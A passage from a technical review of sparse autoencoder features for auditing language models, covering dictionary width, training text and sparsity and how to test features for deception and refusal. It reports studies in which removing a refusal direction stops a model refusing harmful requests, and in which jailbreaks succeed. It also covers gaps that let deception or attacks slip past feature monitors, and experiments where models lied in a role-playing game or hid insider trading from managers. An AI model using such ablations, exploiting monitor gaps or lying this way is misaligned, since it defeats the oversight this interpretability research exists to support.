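The main part of the paper presents a biological weapons feature from the largest dictionary, but the smallest also has one, which is listed in the appendix. Templeton and colleagues didn't trace any of these features from one dictionary to another, so the absence of "treacherous turns" or "biding time" from the first column doesn't show that the smaller dictionary lacked them. For the same reason, we can't conclude that the "secrecy" feature disappeared at 34 million.

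*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an outside commentary, tries to fill this gap by matching feature descriptions. It finds counterparts in the largest dictionary's list for 7 of the 22 safety-related features listed for the smallest. The commentary treats this low number as evidence that dictionaries don't consistently find the same features. A reply points out that the lists aren't exhaustive, and the reply's author was 80% confident that at least some of the missing features would be found in the full dictionary.

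The reply correctly describes what the tally can show. Some of the seven matches are also loose. For example, the commentary pairs "seeming benign but being dangerous underneath" with people fooling or tricking others, which is a different idea. A proper test would run the texts that activate a feature in the smaller dictionary through the larger one and record which features activate. This would require the dictionaries, which Anthropic had not released.

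### Stitching dictionaries together

Researchers can compare dictionaries feature by feature when they have all of them. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask introduced a method for sorting a larger dictionary's features into new ones and versions of old ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) developed the method further, using eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304 and L0s between 35 and 44. The study varied width systematically but did not examine safety concepts.

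The method first adds a single feature's contribution from the larger dictionary to the smaller dictionary's output. The error falls if the smaller dictionary had missed that information, and rises if it already had it, because the output now includes the information twice.

Trying every combination of features would take too long, so the researchers use the directions as a shortcut. They compare the direction $d_i$ of a feature in the larger dictionary with every direction $d'_j$ in the smaller one and call the feature new if even the closest is not very similar:

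$$\max_j \cos(d_i, d'_j) < 0.7$$

Bussmann and Leask checked the shortcut on the dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features by adding each feature of the larger one to the smaller one by itself.

| Features in the larger dictionary | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| New | 628 | 29 |
| Versions of old ones | 281 | 598 |

Features classified as new by the shortcut nearly always added new information, but almost a third of the other features also reduced the error. The cut-off of 0.7 was a judgement based on the data, and Leask and colleagues used 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries, so the exact share of new features is not very reliable.

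One of the new features responds to the phrase "make sure". The most similar feature in the smaller dictionary, with a similarity of only 0.35, responds to words such as "suggest" and "note". The smaller dictionary also reconstructs the model's activations much less accurately when "make sure" appears, so it seems to have missed the concept entirely rather than represented it with other features. By contrast, a single weekday feature in the 768-feature dictionary splits into separate features for Monday, Tuesday and so on in a 49,152-feature dictionary. The direction of the original weekday feature is close to the average of the directions for the individual days.

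Stitching can also replace old features with their newer versions. The researchers link each old feature to every feature in the larger dictionary that points in a similar direction, then swap each linked group as a whole. On average, this lowers L0, because the larger dictionary represents the same information with fewer active features. They can move gradually from one dictionary to the next size up by first adding the new features and then making the swaps.

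Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features from the smaller ones, which suggested that they were combinations. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a small sparse autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 features instead of on a model's activations. It broke the feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people and Germany, among others. The small autoencoder's features closely resembled those of a dictionary of about the same size trained on activations. They accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, but the result suggests that a feature in a wide dictionary may combine broader concepts. A feature for "an employee hiding losses from an auditor" could likewise combine deception, accounting and workplaces, and someone searching the model's features for "deception" might not recognise it.

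Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend trying several widths for each task. A reader of Bussmann and Leask's post similarly argued that at any one width, some features have split too finely while other concepts are too rare to have their own. A stitched dictionary, which combines features from dictionaries of several widths, might avoid both problems. Bussmann and Leask built one with about 40,000 features that reconstructed activations better than their ordinary dictionary of 98,304. But stitched dictionaries also have a much higher L0, which by itself improves reconstruction, so it is hard to say how much the stitching helped.

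An auditor with two dictionaries for the same model could use the shortcut to check whether a safety feature in one has a match in the other. If the nearest direction is far away, the concept probably has no single counterpart in the other dictionary. A close match is weaker evidence that the feature still works. In the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, features with similar directions mostly fired on the same text, but absorption can make such features fire on different text, so the auditor still has to run both on labelled examples.

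### More features also mean more lucky matches

A larger dictionary has more features that could match any given concept, and some will match by accident. Suppose an auditor has ten deceptive passages and ten honest ones, and each feature has a one-half chance of firing on any passage, whatever its content. The chance that a given feature fires on all ten deceptive passages and none of the honest ones is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The auditor should therefore expect about one accidental match among a million alive features, and about 11 among 12 million. These numbers are only an illustration, because real features fire far less often and aren't independent. Testing the chosen feature on fresh examples would expose most of these false matches.

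*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) corrects for this effect by subtracting the score of an untrained dictionary of the same size. It compares features with human labels on photographs, such as the colour of a bird's plumage. After the correction, wider dictionaries did not always score better. On one image model, matches between single features and concepts peaked at 512 features for BatchTopK dictionaries but generally improved up to 2,048 for TopK dictionaries. Rarity also mattered, as the dictionary had no feature for purple underparts, which very few of the birds have.

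*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports another sweep, which varied both width and L0. Its 15 concepts included chain saws, a species of fish, and one-star and four-star reviews. With ReLU dictionaries, 13 of the concepts were easiest to detect using several features together. But when the comparison also included TopK dictionaries, 12 of the 15 reached their best score with a single TopK feature. The number of features needed also tended to rise with L0. So if a search finds no single good feature for a concept, the cause may be the dictionary's design or sparsity, and a wider dictionary wouldn't necessarily help. None of these concepts concerns safety, and the image dictionaries are far smaller than Anthropic's.

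### Changing the training text instead

According to the frequency rule, making a concept more common in the training text should help as much as adding features. Suppose a dictionary has 32,768 features, all alive, and the concept again appears once in 5 million tokens. If the rule holds at this size, the concept is about 150 times too rare to have an even chance of getting its own feature. The trainer could widen the dictionary to about 5 million alive features, or keep the width and choose text in which the concept appears about 150 times as often.

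Templeton and colleagues couldn't confirm that the second option would work. They trained their dictionaries on text that closely resembled Claude's own training text, so they didn't know whether the dictionary's exposure to a concept mattered or the model's. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) separated the two by training dictionaries on different text while keeping the model the same.

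Kissane and colleagues studied refusal in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small Chinese chat model. Arditi and colleagues had already found a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request. Kissane and colleagues computed this direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, by averaging the activations at the end of the harmful ones and subtracting the average for the harmless ones. This gave them a known target, which is unusual for a safety concept. They then trained one dictionary on the Pile, a large collection of mostly ordinary text, and another on LmSys-Chat-1M, a set of real conversations with chatbots. Both dictionaries had 32,768 features and were trained on 400 million tokens, and they wrapped the Pile text in the same chat format.

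The dictionary trained on chat data reconstructed the refusal direction much more accurately than the one trained on the Pile. To see how many features were needed to approximate the direction, the researchers ranked each dictionary's features by how differently they fired on harmful and harmless instructions, then fitted the best combination of the top-ranked ones. It took more than 32 features from the Pile dictionary to approximate the direction better than a single feature from the chat dictionary did.

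That feature fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest feature in the Pile dictionary was broader and fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they appeared. Removing the chat feature's direction from the model's activations prevented refusals of harmful requests slightly more reliably than removing the refusal direction did. Removing the Pile feature's direction worked less well.

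The training text mattered more than the version of the model. A dictionary trained on the base model's activations on conversations captured the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. Kissane and colleagues explain the results with the frequency rule: the Pile contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful instructions, so a dictionary of this size is unlikely to learn a feature for them.

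This is the most direct evidence that the choice of text can decide whether a safety concept has its own feature. It comes from one small model with one dictionary of each kind, all of the original ReLU design, so chance in training could explain some of the difference. The researchers measured directions and steering, but not how many harmful requests the feature would detect. They also didn't train a wider Pile dictionary, so we don't know how much extra width would have achieved the same result.

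Anthropic tried a similar approach at a much larger scale. *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, reports that even the 34-million-feature dictionary had few features specific to biological weapons. This is surprising because the appendix of *Scaling Monosemanticity* lists at least seven features on biological weapons or engineered viruses. A likely explanation is that the team was later looking for features that respond to harmful requests, which a feature labelled from web pages about bioterrorism may not do well. The most relevant features they found also covered materials for making bombs and drugs. After the team added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training mix, the most useful feature for recognising harmful prompts was about modifying pathogens, and another was about spreading viral particles.

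*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a follow-up by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, found that the extra biology text improved feature-based classifiers on every test set except the one written by people. The other test sets were synthetic, like the added text, so part of the benefit may have come from that resemblance. An auditor who writes or generates training text for a concept should test the resulting features on examples from another source.

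A dictionary can also be trained only on text from one domain. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These explained roughly 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same widths, from about 16,000 to a million features, across the L0s they tested. Some features were as specific as "infectious mononucleosis", and they argue that researchers should stop relying on ever larger general dictionaries. The examples all had the same layout, though, which may have made them easier to reconstruct. Better reconstruction of medical text also doesn't guarantee that a particular disease has a reliable feature.

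Adapting an existing dictionary takes the fewest resources. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, began with a general dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 2B and only 9,200 tokens of physics text. They used a search model to find 13.9 million tokens of similar text in a large web collection, and continued training the dictionary on those. As a control, they continued training the same original dictionary on the whole web collection. The specialised version had features that promoted more of the rare words in physics papers, and repeating the experiment with toxic text gave the same result. This measures which words the features make the model more likely to produce, and is weaker evidence about when they fire. Continued training can also improve reconstruction by adjusting all the old features slightly, so an auditor should check whether any new ones have appeared.

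Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss to give rare concepts more weight. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which a rare concept contributes very little. Their alternative, called tilted empirical risk minimisation, combines the losses $L_i$ of the *n* examples in a batch as

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{tL_i}\right),$$

where a larger *t* puts more weight on the worst examples. Suppose 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one rare example has a loss of 5. Cutting the rare example's loss to 3 lowers the ordinary average only from 1.04 to 1.02. With *t* = 2, the tilted loss falls from 2.71 to 1.21, so training has a much stronger reason to represent the rare case. The researchers describe the result as a trade of precision for recall, which would suit an auditor who can afford to read some false alarms.

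All of these methods require the auditor to know in advance what to look for, whereas a general dictionary might reveal a concept that nobody had thought of. Specialised dictionaries also do worse on other text. Kissane and colleagues' chat dictionary explained 74% of the variance on the Pile, compared with 81% for the dictionary trained on the Pile. For deception, the right text is also hard to find. Training on more stories about liars would probably produce finer features for such stories, but a feature for the model's own deception would need many transcripts in which the model deceives someone. An auditor who had those transcripts could also train a simpler detector on far fewer of them. In the refusal experiment, 64 pairs of instructions were enough to find the refusal direction, while even the smallest set of chat text used to train a dictionary contained 100 million tokens.

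## Choosing a sparsity: sweeps that counted safety features

After settling the width and training text, an auditor still has to choose *k*, the number of features that may be active at once. The most direct evidence comes from *Safe-SAIL*, in which Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted safety features at five settings of *k*. They trained TopK dictionaries for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, each with 20,480 features, ten times the 2,048 numbers in each activation. The dictionaries were trained on the output of the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, in layer 17, near the middle of the model.

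### Counting features with paired queries

A feature that fires on violent text may be responding to the violence or to something that often accompanies it, such as news reports. To separate the two, the researchers had a language model rewrite each risky query to remove the risky concept and change as little else as possible. They built 10,000 pairs of original and rewritten queries about politics, pornography, violence and terror.

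The rewriting was imperfect. In one pair, the original describes a man who stabs two people at a foot spa and takes a hostage before police shoot him dead. The rewritten version calls the stabbing an "altercation" but keeps the hostage. A feature for hostage-taking would therefore fire on both versions and seem unrelated to crime.

For each feature, the researchers calculated how often it fired on the original query but not on the rewritten one:

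$$\text{freq} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i\,(1 - D_i)$$

Here *n* is the number of pairs, $C_i$ is 1 if the feature fires on the original query in pair *i* and 0 otherwise, and $D_i$ is the same for the rewritten query. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, a feature fires on the insulting query in 400, on the polite version in 50, and on both in 40. Its freq is (400 − 40)/1,000, or 0.36.

The researchers compared whole dictionaries by counting the features with a freq above 0.25 and by averaging freq over all the features. Neither measure requires knowing what a feature means, so the researchers could choose a dictionary before paying for a language model to explain its features.

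For the final list of safety features, the researchers kept those with a precision above 75% and a recall above 20% on a benchmark of more than 70 narrower categories. The feature in the example passes, with a precision of 89% and a recall of 40%. A language model then wrote a label for each feature. The researchers scored each label by having another model use it to predict where the feature would fire, then correlating the predictions with the real activations.

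| *k* | Reconstruction error | Features with freq above 0.25 | Safety features | Average label score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 | 0.38 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 | none |

Reconstruction improved at every step, but the number of safety features peaked at *k* = 200 and then fell to zero. An auditor who chose the dictionary with the best reconstruction would have had no safety features. These counts are the same as in the 2025 preprint by Weng and colleagues, although the total number of features they released from five layers fell from 2,059 in the preprint to 1,758 in the published version.

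The count of features with a freq above 0.25 put the five dictionaries in the same order as the final count. Some of this agreement comes from the method, because the researchers also used paired queries to select the final features.

The number of safety features also depended on which of the model's activations the dictionary was trained on. At *k* = 200, a dictionary trained on the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) had 505 safety features, less than half as many as one trained on the MLP output in the same layer.

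### What the count does and doesn't measure

More safety features don't mean better detection. A feature can pass the filter while missing almost 80% of its category, and Weng and colleagues expected most of the features to be precise but narrow. If a dictionary replaced one reliable feature for insults with five that each caught a quarter of the insults, the count would rise by four. The peak at *k* = 200 therefore shows where the dictionary divided these topics most finely. An auditor would still have to measure how many cases the features catch together.

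One of their experiments shows how a group of features can miss a case. They asked the model what each of 20 adult websites was for, 50 times per site, and recorded three features related to adult content. The features generally fired on sites the model identified as pornographic. For onlyfans.com, the model confidently described an adult site, but all three features barely fired.

In another case, features for sexual exploitation fired strongly on a harmful request in English, which the model refused. On the same request in Hindi, they fired weakly or not at all, and the model complied. The researchers concluded that the model had not understood what the Hindi request involved. So when a feature doesn't fire, the dictionary may have missed something the model recognised, or the model may not have recognised it.

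The fall to zero at *k* = 2,000 may also be partly due to how features were counted. At that setting, the average feature is active on almost 10% of tokens. If a feature counts as firing on a query whenever it fires on at least one token, and its activity is spread randomly, the average feature would fire on about 95% of 30-token queries, compared with 25% at *k* = 200 and 3% at *k* = 20. A feature that fires on nearly every original and nearly every rewritten query has a precision of about 50% and fails the filter, even if it fires much more strongly on the originals. An auditor could still use such a feature by setting a threshold above zero.

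Weng and colleagues explain the fall differently. They found that the features' directions overlapped least at about *k* = 500, and they argue that as the directions spread out, fewer remain for the small region that safety topics occupy. They tested this with a toy dictionary of 40 features for 20-dimensional data. One direction represented safety, and to imitate a rare topic, they weighted errors along it a tenth as much as other errors. The number of features that distinguished safety data from other data again peaked at a lower *k* than the one that minimized overlap. Both explanations could be partly right.

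The sweep has several limits that matter to an auditor. It used one model, one layer and one width. It included no values between 20 and 200 or between 200 and 500, so the peak could be well below or above 200. The training text also included risky messages that the researchers picked out of Alibaba's business traffic. By the frequency rule, these messages should give the four topics more features than ordinary web text would.

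All four topics also describe a text's subject matter, and none of them is deception. The researchers list deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, as future work. A model can deceive someone in ordinary words, so the best *k* for finding features about pornography may be a poor guide to the best *k* for finding features related to deception.

### Whether the wrong L0 corrupts the directions

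Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that at any other value features become mixtures of concepts. They regard this mixing as a form of hedging, but one that can occur even when every concept has a feature, because the dictionary can't use enough features at once. Researchers often treat the choice of L0 as a matter of preference, since a lower value gives a simpler description and a higher one gives a more accurate reconstruction.

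A small constructed example shows why. Suppose deception and persuasion have perpendicular directions of length 1. Of 1,000 passages, 800 contain one or the other and 200 contain both, so the true L0 is 1.2. The dictionary has a feature for each concept but may use only one per passage. If each feature points exactly along its concept, the dictionary reconstructs the 800 passages perfectly and has a squared error of 1 on each of the other 200. If the two features lean towards each other by an angle θ, the total error is

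$$800\sin^2\theta + 200\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

This falls from 200 at θ = 0 to about 153 at θ = 13°. For very small angles the first term barely grows while the second falls steadily, so training starts to tilt the features even if the concepts rarely occur together.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that a dictionary with the correct features is not even a local optimum when L0 is too low. In a test with five synthetic concepts and a true L0 of 2, they started one dictionary at the correct solution but allowed it an L0 of only 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. As in narrow dictionaries, the feature for one concept gained a negative amount of other concepts that tended not to occur with it. A deception feature with a negative amount of "computer code" could therefore miss a model's lies about code it has written.

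In a larger test with 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11, every feature was wrong at an L0 of 5, but many were still correct at 18. The correct dictionary, limited to an L0 of 5, had a reconstruction error of 4.88, while the trained dictionary with its mixed features had an error of 2.73, so a researcher comparing them by reconstruction would pick the wrong one. Raising L0 to the correct value later in training didn't fully repair the features, but lowering it from a value that was too high did produce correct ones, so starting high is safer when the correct L0 is unknown.

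The true L0 of a real language model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for it by measuring how much the features' directions overlap, since features that contain pieces of the same concepts should point in more similar directions. For a dictionary with *h* features and decoder directions $d_i$, their measure is the average similarity over all pairs:

$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

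In the toy model, this overlap was lowest at the true L0. They then trained BatchTopK dictionaries of 32,768 features for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many L0s and tested them on more than 100 classification tasks with classifiers limited to a few features. For both models, the classifiers did best at an L0 of about 200, just above the point below which the overlap rose sharply. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, and all the Gemma Scope 2 targets given earlier are below 200. If the argument is right, most of the dictionaries available to outside auditors are too sparse.

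The measure is better at ruling out bad values than at finding the best one. For one layer of Gemma, the overlap was almost flat over a wide range of L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also saw signs that an L0 of 750 was too high for some features and too low for others, so a single L0 may never suit every concept. JumpReLU dictionaries, which give each feature its own threshold, did better than BatchTopK ones at high L0, so they are probably the safer choice for an auditor who wants to avoid a low L0.

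*Safe-SAIL* gives this argument limited support. Its peak also falls at 200, and both studies suggest that an L0 of about 20 is too low. The agreement is otherwise weak, because Weng and colleagues tried only a few settings and counted narrow features, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how well a few features classify text. In *Safe-SAIL*, the directions overlapped least near *k* = 500, so choosing the setting with the least overlap would have lost a third of the safety features.

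The label scores are also evidence against the idea that a low L0 mixes concepts together. If it did, labels should fit worse at *k* = 20 than at *k* = 200, but they fitted better (0.37 compared with 0.29). A language model also rated the labels as slightly less mixed at *k* = 20. This evidence is limited because the scores cover only the features that passed the filter, and someone who labels a feature from its strong activations may overlook a small amount of a second concept. But *Safe-SAIL* gives no direct evidence that the safety features in its sparsest dictionary had been corrupted.

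### SAEBench and its test of hazardous knowledge

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) varied both width and L0 and measured much more than reconstruction. They trained more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features and L0s from 20 to 1,000. They also tested Gemma Scope dictionaries of up to a million features for Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

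One of their eight tests, adapted from work by Farrell and colleagues, directly concerns safety. It measures whether turning off a few features can remove dangerous biology knowledge from a model. The researchers record how often each feature fires on biology texts related to hazardous knowledge and on Wikipedia articles. They discard features that fire too often on Wikipedia and keep the 10 or 20 that fire most often on the biology texts. Whenever one of these features fires, they replace its value with a large negative number.

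The model then answers multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and four other subjects, such as geography and computer science. The researchers try 16 combinations of settings and keep those that preserve at least 99% accuracy on the other subjects. The dictionary's score depends on the lowest dangerous-biology accuracy among the combinations they keep.

The clearest pattern they report for this test is that dictionaries from the latest layers they tested (layer 19 in the smaller Gemma model and layer 31 in the larger one) scored near zero at every width, while those from earlier layers did better. An auditor who tried only a late layer might wrongly blame the dictionary's width for the low score.

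The score is also only a rough measure of how well features detect a topic. By a late layer, the model may already have used the knowledge, so a feature could detect the topic perfectly and still have no effect on the answer. A dictionary can also score well without isolating dangerous knowledge, because the test compares biology with general text and then checks for damage only in subjects unrelated to biology. Features that disabled all of the model's biology knowledge would pass. The test covers only one kind of hazard because Gemma 2 2B performed well enough on only one of the existing question sets.

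The other tests use harmless stand-ins such as professions, product reviews and spelling. The table gives the main trends.

| What the test measures | Wider dictionary | Higher L0 |
|---|---|---|
| How well the model predicts text from the reconstruction | better | better |
| How well a label predicts when a feature fires | better | often worse |
| Absorption | more, though only slightly in nested dictionaries | less |
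| Classification with a few features | little difference | best at moderate values |
| Removing an unwanted correlation, such as gender from a classifier of professions | worse in most designs, better in nested ones | best at moderate values |
| Disrupting one category without affecting others | worse in Gemma Scope | better |

Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50–150 as a compromise. This is lower than the 200 suggested by *Sparse but Wrong*, partly because they also consider how easily people can understand the features. Even within SAEBench, the range doesn't suit every task. The best single-feature classification results came from ReLU dictionaries with 65,000 features and an L0 above 200.

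Training may also explain part of the effect of width. All the dictionaries trained for the study used the same 500 million tokens, so the wider ones had fewer examples per feature. Still, the main trends also appeared in the separately trained Gemma Scope dictionaries.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

A difference between two dictionaries is useful only if it is larger than the noise in the test. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who helped build SAEBench, checked six of its current tests. Chanin repeated each test on the same dictionary with different random seeds, tracked scores during training, and compared scores with the ground truth on synthetic data.

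The last two tests in the table proved unreliable. When many features were removed, scores on both got worse with training, which would mean that an untrained dictionary was better than a trained one. Chanin also built a perfect dictionary for the synthetic data, and it scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on the test of removing unwanted correlations. Scores on the test of disrupting one category barely correlated with how closely a dictionary's directions matched the true ones. An auditor should therefore disregard the trends in those two rows, including the apparent advantage of a higher L0 for keeping categories separate.

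Classification with a few features was more reliable. In the original version, two dictionaries must differ by about 0.035 in single-feature accuracy before one can be confident that the difference is real, and most scores fall within a narrow range. A newer version uses 113 datasets instead of five and lowers this threshold to 0.004, but it still had difficulty distinguishing dictionaries of the same design. On many of the tests, each of three training runs of the same four nested dictionaries produced a different winner.

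Chanin's audit did not check the hazardous-knowledge test, because that test needs a chat model and the audit used base models. The one SAEBench result that directly concerns safety therefore has no estimate of its noise. The audit also left out the absorption test, which is meant to diagnose a particular failure, not to rank dictionaries overall.

Synthetic data can also show how L0 affects the two kinds of error an auditor cares about. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 known concepts, some correlated and some arranged in families, like animals and breeds of dog. Each activation contained 34 concepts on average. They then trained dictionaries of 4,096 features at L0s from 15 to 45 and checked whether each feature fired when its best-matching concept was present.

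As L0 increased, recall rose and precision fell. No design did well on both, and the best average F1 score was about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for linear probes trained on the same activations. Every concept in this data is a direction by construction, so concepts with some other shape can't explain the dictionaries' errors. Recovering concepts from a real model is likely to be harder.

These results help explain why studies recommend such different L0s. In Chanin's synthetic tests, the features' directions still closely matched the true ones at high L0, but their firing became less accurate once L0 passed a certain point. A feature that fires too often is a problem for someone who treats any activation as an alarm, but a classifier with access to the feature's strength can tolerate it by setting its own threshold. The peak near an L0 of 200 in *Sparse but Wrong* comes from classifiers that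 choose their own thresholds, whereas *Safe-SAIL* counts whether features fire.

For monitoring, where a miss is usually worse than a false alarm, it makes sense to choose an L0 towards the upper end of the recommended range and then use labelled examples to set a threshold for each feature. The auditor can later lower a threshold to recover weak activations it excluded, but this can't recover a concept that the dictionary has set to zero.

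### Sparsity in two safety applications

A dictionary can also be used without picking out a safety feature. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted dictionaries into models so that later layers received the reconstruction instead of the original activation. They measured how often attacks meant to get around the models' refusals succeeded. For Gemma 2 9B, they varied L0 while keeping the layer and the width of 16,000 features fixed. The table shows the success rate of attacks developed against unmodified models, with about 218 harmful prompts at each setting.

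| L0 | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.9% |
| 36 | 3.2% |
| 68 | 14.4% |
| 138 | 15.6% |
| 310 | 21.2% |

Fewer attacks succeeded with sparser dictionaries. Saiyed and colleagues suggest that a sparse reconstruction removes the patterns the attacks depend on. But a reconstruction from 11 features also loses much of what the model needs to do anything well, and an attack will fail if the model can't write a coherent answer. The low success rate at an L0 of 11 therefore doesn't show that the dictionary preserved refusal particularly well.

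The sweep also gives auditors a reason to be cautious about very sparse dictionaries. If the reconstruction leaves out whatever makes an attack work, an auditor who uses the dictionary's features to monitor the original model may miss the attack. The study did not test this, but an auditor could by comparing feature activations on successful and unsuccessful attacks at each L0.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, used dictionaries to detect unsafe inputs without any unsafe examples. Their simpler method clusters safe inputs by which features they activate and how strongly. It then keeps only the features that fire most often on safe inputs, a small fraction of the dictionary. A new input gets a high score if its values on those features are far from the centre of the nearest cluster.

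The researchers measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe input scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, where 0.5 is guessing. This ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 on five models with at least 8 billion parameters and was 0.76 on a model with 1.5 billion. A linear probe trained on unsafe examples scored at least 0.97 on all six. A standard outlier detector not limited to a small set of features was slightly worse on most of the models but better on one, Gemma 4 26B.

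Chen and colleagues varied both the sparsity penalty and the number of features they kept, but the scores above compare models and methods, not L0 values. The scores also concern a different kind of sparsity from the one an auditor sets when training a dictionary. The method works because similar inputs share most of their active features. For some of the models, about 100 of 16,384 features are active on an average input.

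This approach does not need the dictionary to have a feature for deception or any other danger. It would probably discard such a feature, because the feature would seldom fire on safe inputs. The approach may therefore be less sensitive to splitting and absorption among rare safety features, but it can only flag inputs as unusual. An auditor would still have to work out whether a flagged input was dangerous or merely unlike the safe examples.

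## Checking that a named feature fires when the model deceives, refuses or flatters

An auditor with a trained dictionary has to find the few features, among thousands or millions, that might represent deception, refusal or flattery. Researchers search in three main ways, and each can turn up a feature that doesn't detect the behaviour. The auditor therefore has to test every candidate on cases that weren't used to choose it.

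### Finding candidates and testing them

The quickest method is to search the labels. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries, anyone can search for a word such as "deception" and see features with related labels. A label describes the texts on which its feature fires strongly, and those texts may have little to do with the model's own behaviour.

Comparing two sets of prompts makes labels unnecessary. The auditor runs the model on honest and deceptive prompts, averages each feature's activation over each set, and ranks the features by the gap:

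$$\Delta_i = \left|\bar f_i^{\,\text{deceptive}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{honest}}\right|$$

A large gap doesn't guarantee high recall. Suppose feature A has a value of 100 on one deceptive prompt in ten, feature B has a value of 5 on every deceptive prompt, and both are zero on honest prompts. A's gap is 10 and B's is 5, so A ranks higher, although its recall is 10% and B's is 100%. A feature can also rank high because it responds to something else that differs between the two sets, such as a word that appears only in the deceptive prompts.

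The third method, steering, can show that a feature influences the behaviour, but not that the feature activates when the model behaves that way without steering.

To measure a candidate feature's recall, the auditor needs new cases of the behaviour, preferably from a different setting. The auditor also needs similar cases without the behaviour, to check for false alarms. Even if the feature fires on all 30 lies in a small test, its true recall could still be as low as 88% (the bottom of the 95% confidence interval). If those lies are all of one kind, the test also doesn't measure recall on other kinds.

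### Lies in a game of secret roles

Deception is hard to test because an observer often can't tell a lie from a mistake. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with an adaptation of the party game Secret Hitler. The five players are three Liberals, a Fascist and the Fascist Leader, who wins by becoming president. The prompt makes the model the Fascist Leader and includes an instruction to play ruthlessly to win and an invented record of five rounds. In the sixth round, other players ask the model directly which party it belongs to. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them. Because the prompt states the model's role, a claim to be a Liberal is a lie.

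All 38 models tested lied at least once, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials. Grok 3 lied in 2 of 10, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lied every time. Because the prompt orders the model to win, these results don't measure how often models lie without such an order, but they do provide clear lies on which to test a feature.

DeLeeuw and colleagues studied features in a Gemma 2 model, probably the one with 9 billion parameters, using a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 features. They searched the feature labels for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "manipulation", then checked which of the matching features fired when a model lied.

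| Label | During the lies |
|---|---|
| Deception and betrayal | mostly dormant |
| Deception and manipulation | mostly dormant |
| Falsehoods in political speech | mostly dormant |
| Misinformation in news contexts | mostly dormant |
| Secrecy in interactions | fired reliably |

The four deception features were also mostly inactive on selected examples from an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its insider trading from its managers. Gemma was given these lies as input, so the examples test whether a feature fires on a lie in text that Gemma did not write.

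DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report the dictionary's layer or L0, how many transcripts they checked, or the share of lies on which each feature fired, so readers can't calculate any feature's recall from the paper.

The "secrecy" feature is also less promising than it looks, because the whole prompt is about secret loyalties and hidden roles. A feature for secrecy as a subject would fire whether or not the model lied. An auditor could check this by changing the model's role to Liberal and leaving the rest of the game alone, so that the model would give much the same speech truthfully. If the feature fired in, say, 95 of 100 lying speeches and 93 of 100 honest ones, it would be responding to the game rather than the lie. Repeating the comparison in another version of the game, such as the one in which DeLeeuw and colleagues replaced the parties with snails and slugs, would rule out features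 that respond only to words like "Fascist".

The team also tried steering, using the snail version and Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B. They turned more than 100 hand-picked features up and down, including one labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". Turning a single deception feature all the way down never stopped the model from lying, though it sometimes changed the wording of the lie. The same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so steering worked for at least some concepts.

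There were a few exceptions. Turning three features down together occasionally prevented the lie but left the model barely coherent. Turning up a feature labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise wouldn't. Turning up one labelled for linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions, which was unexpected given its label.

### Features that change under deceptive instructions

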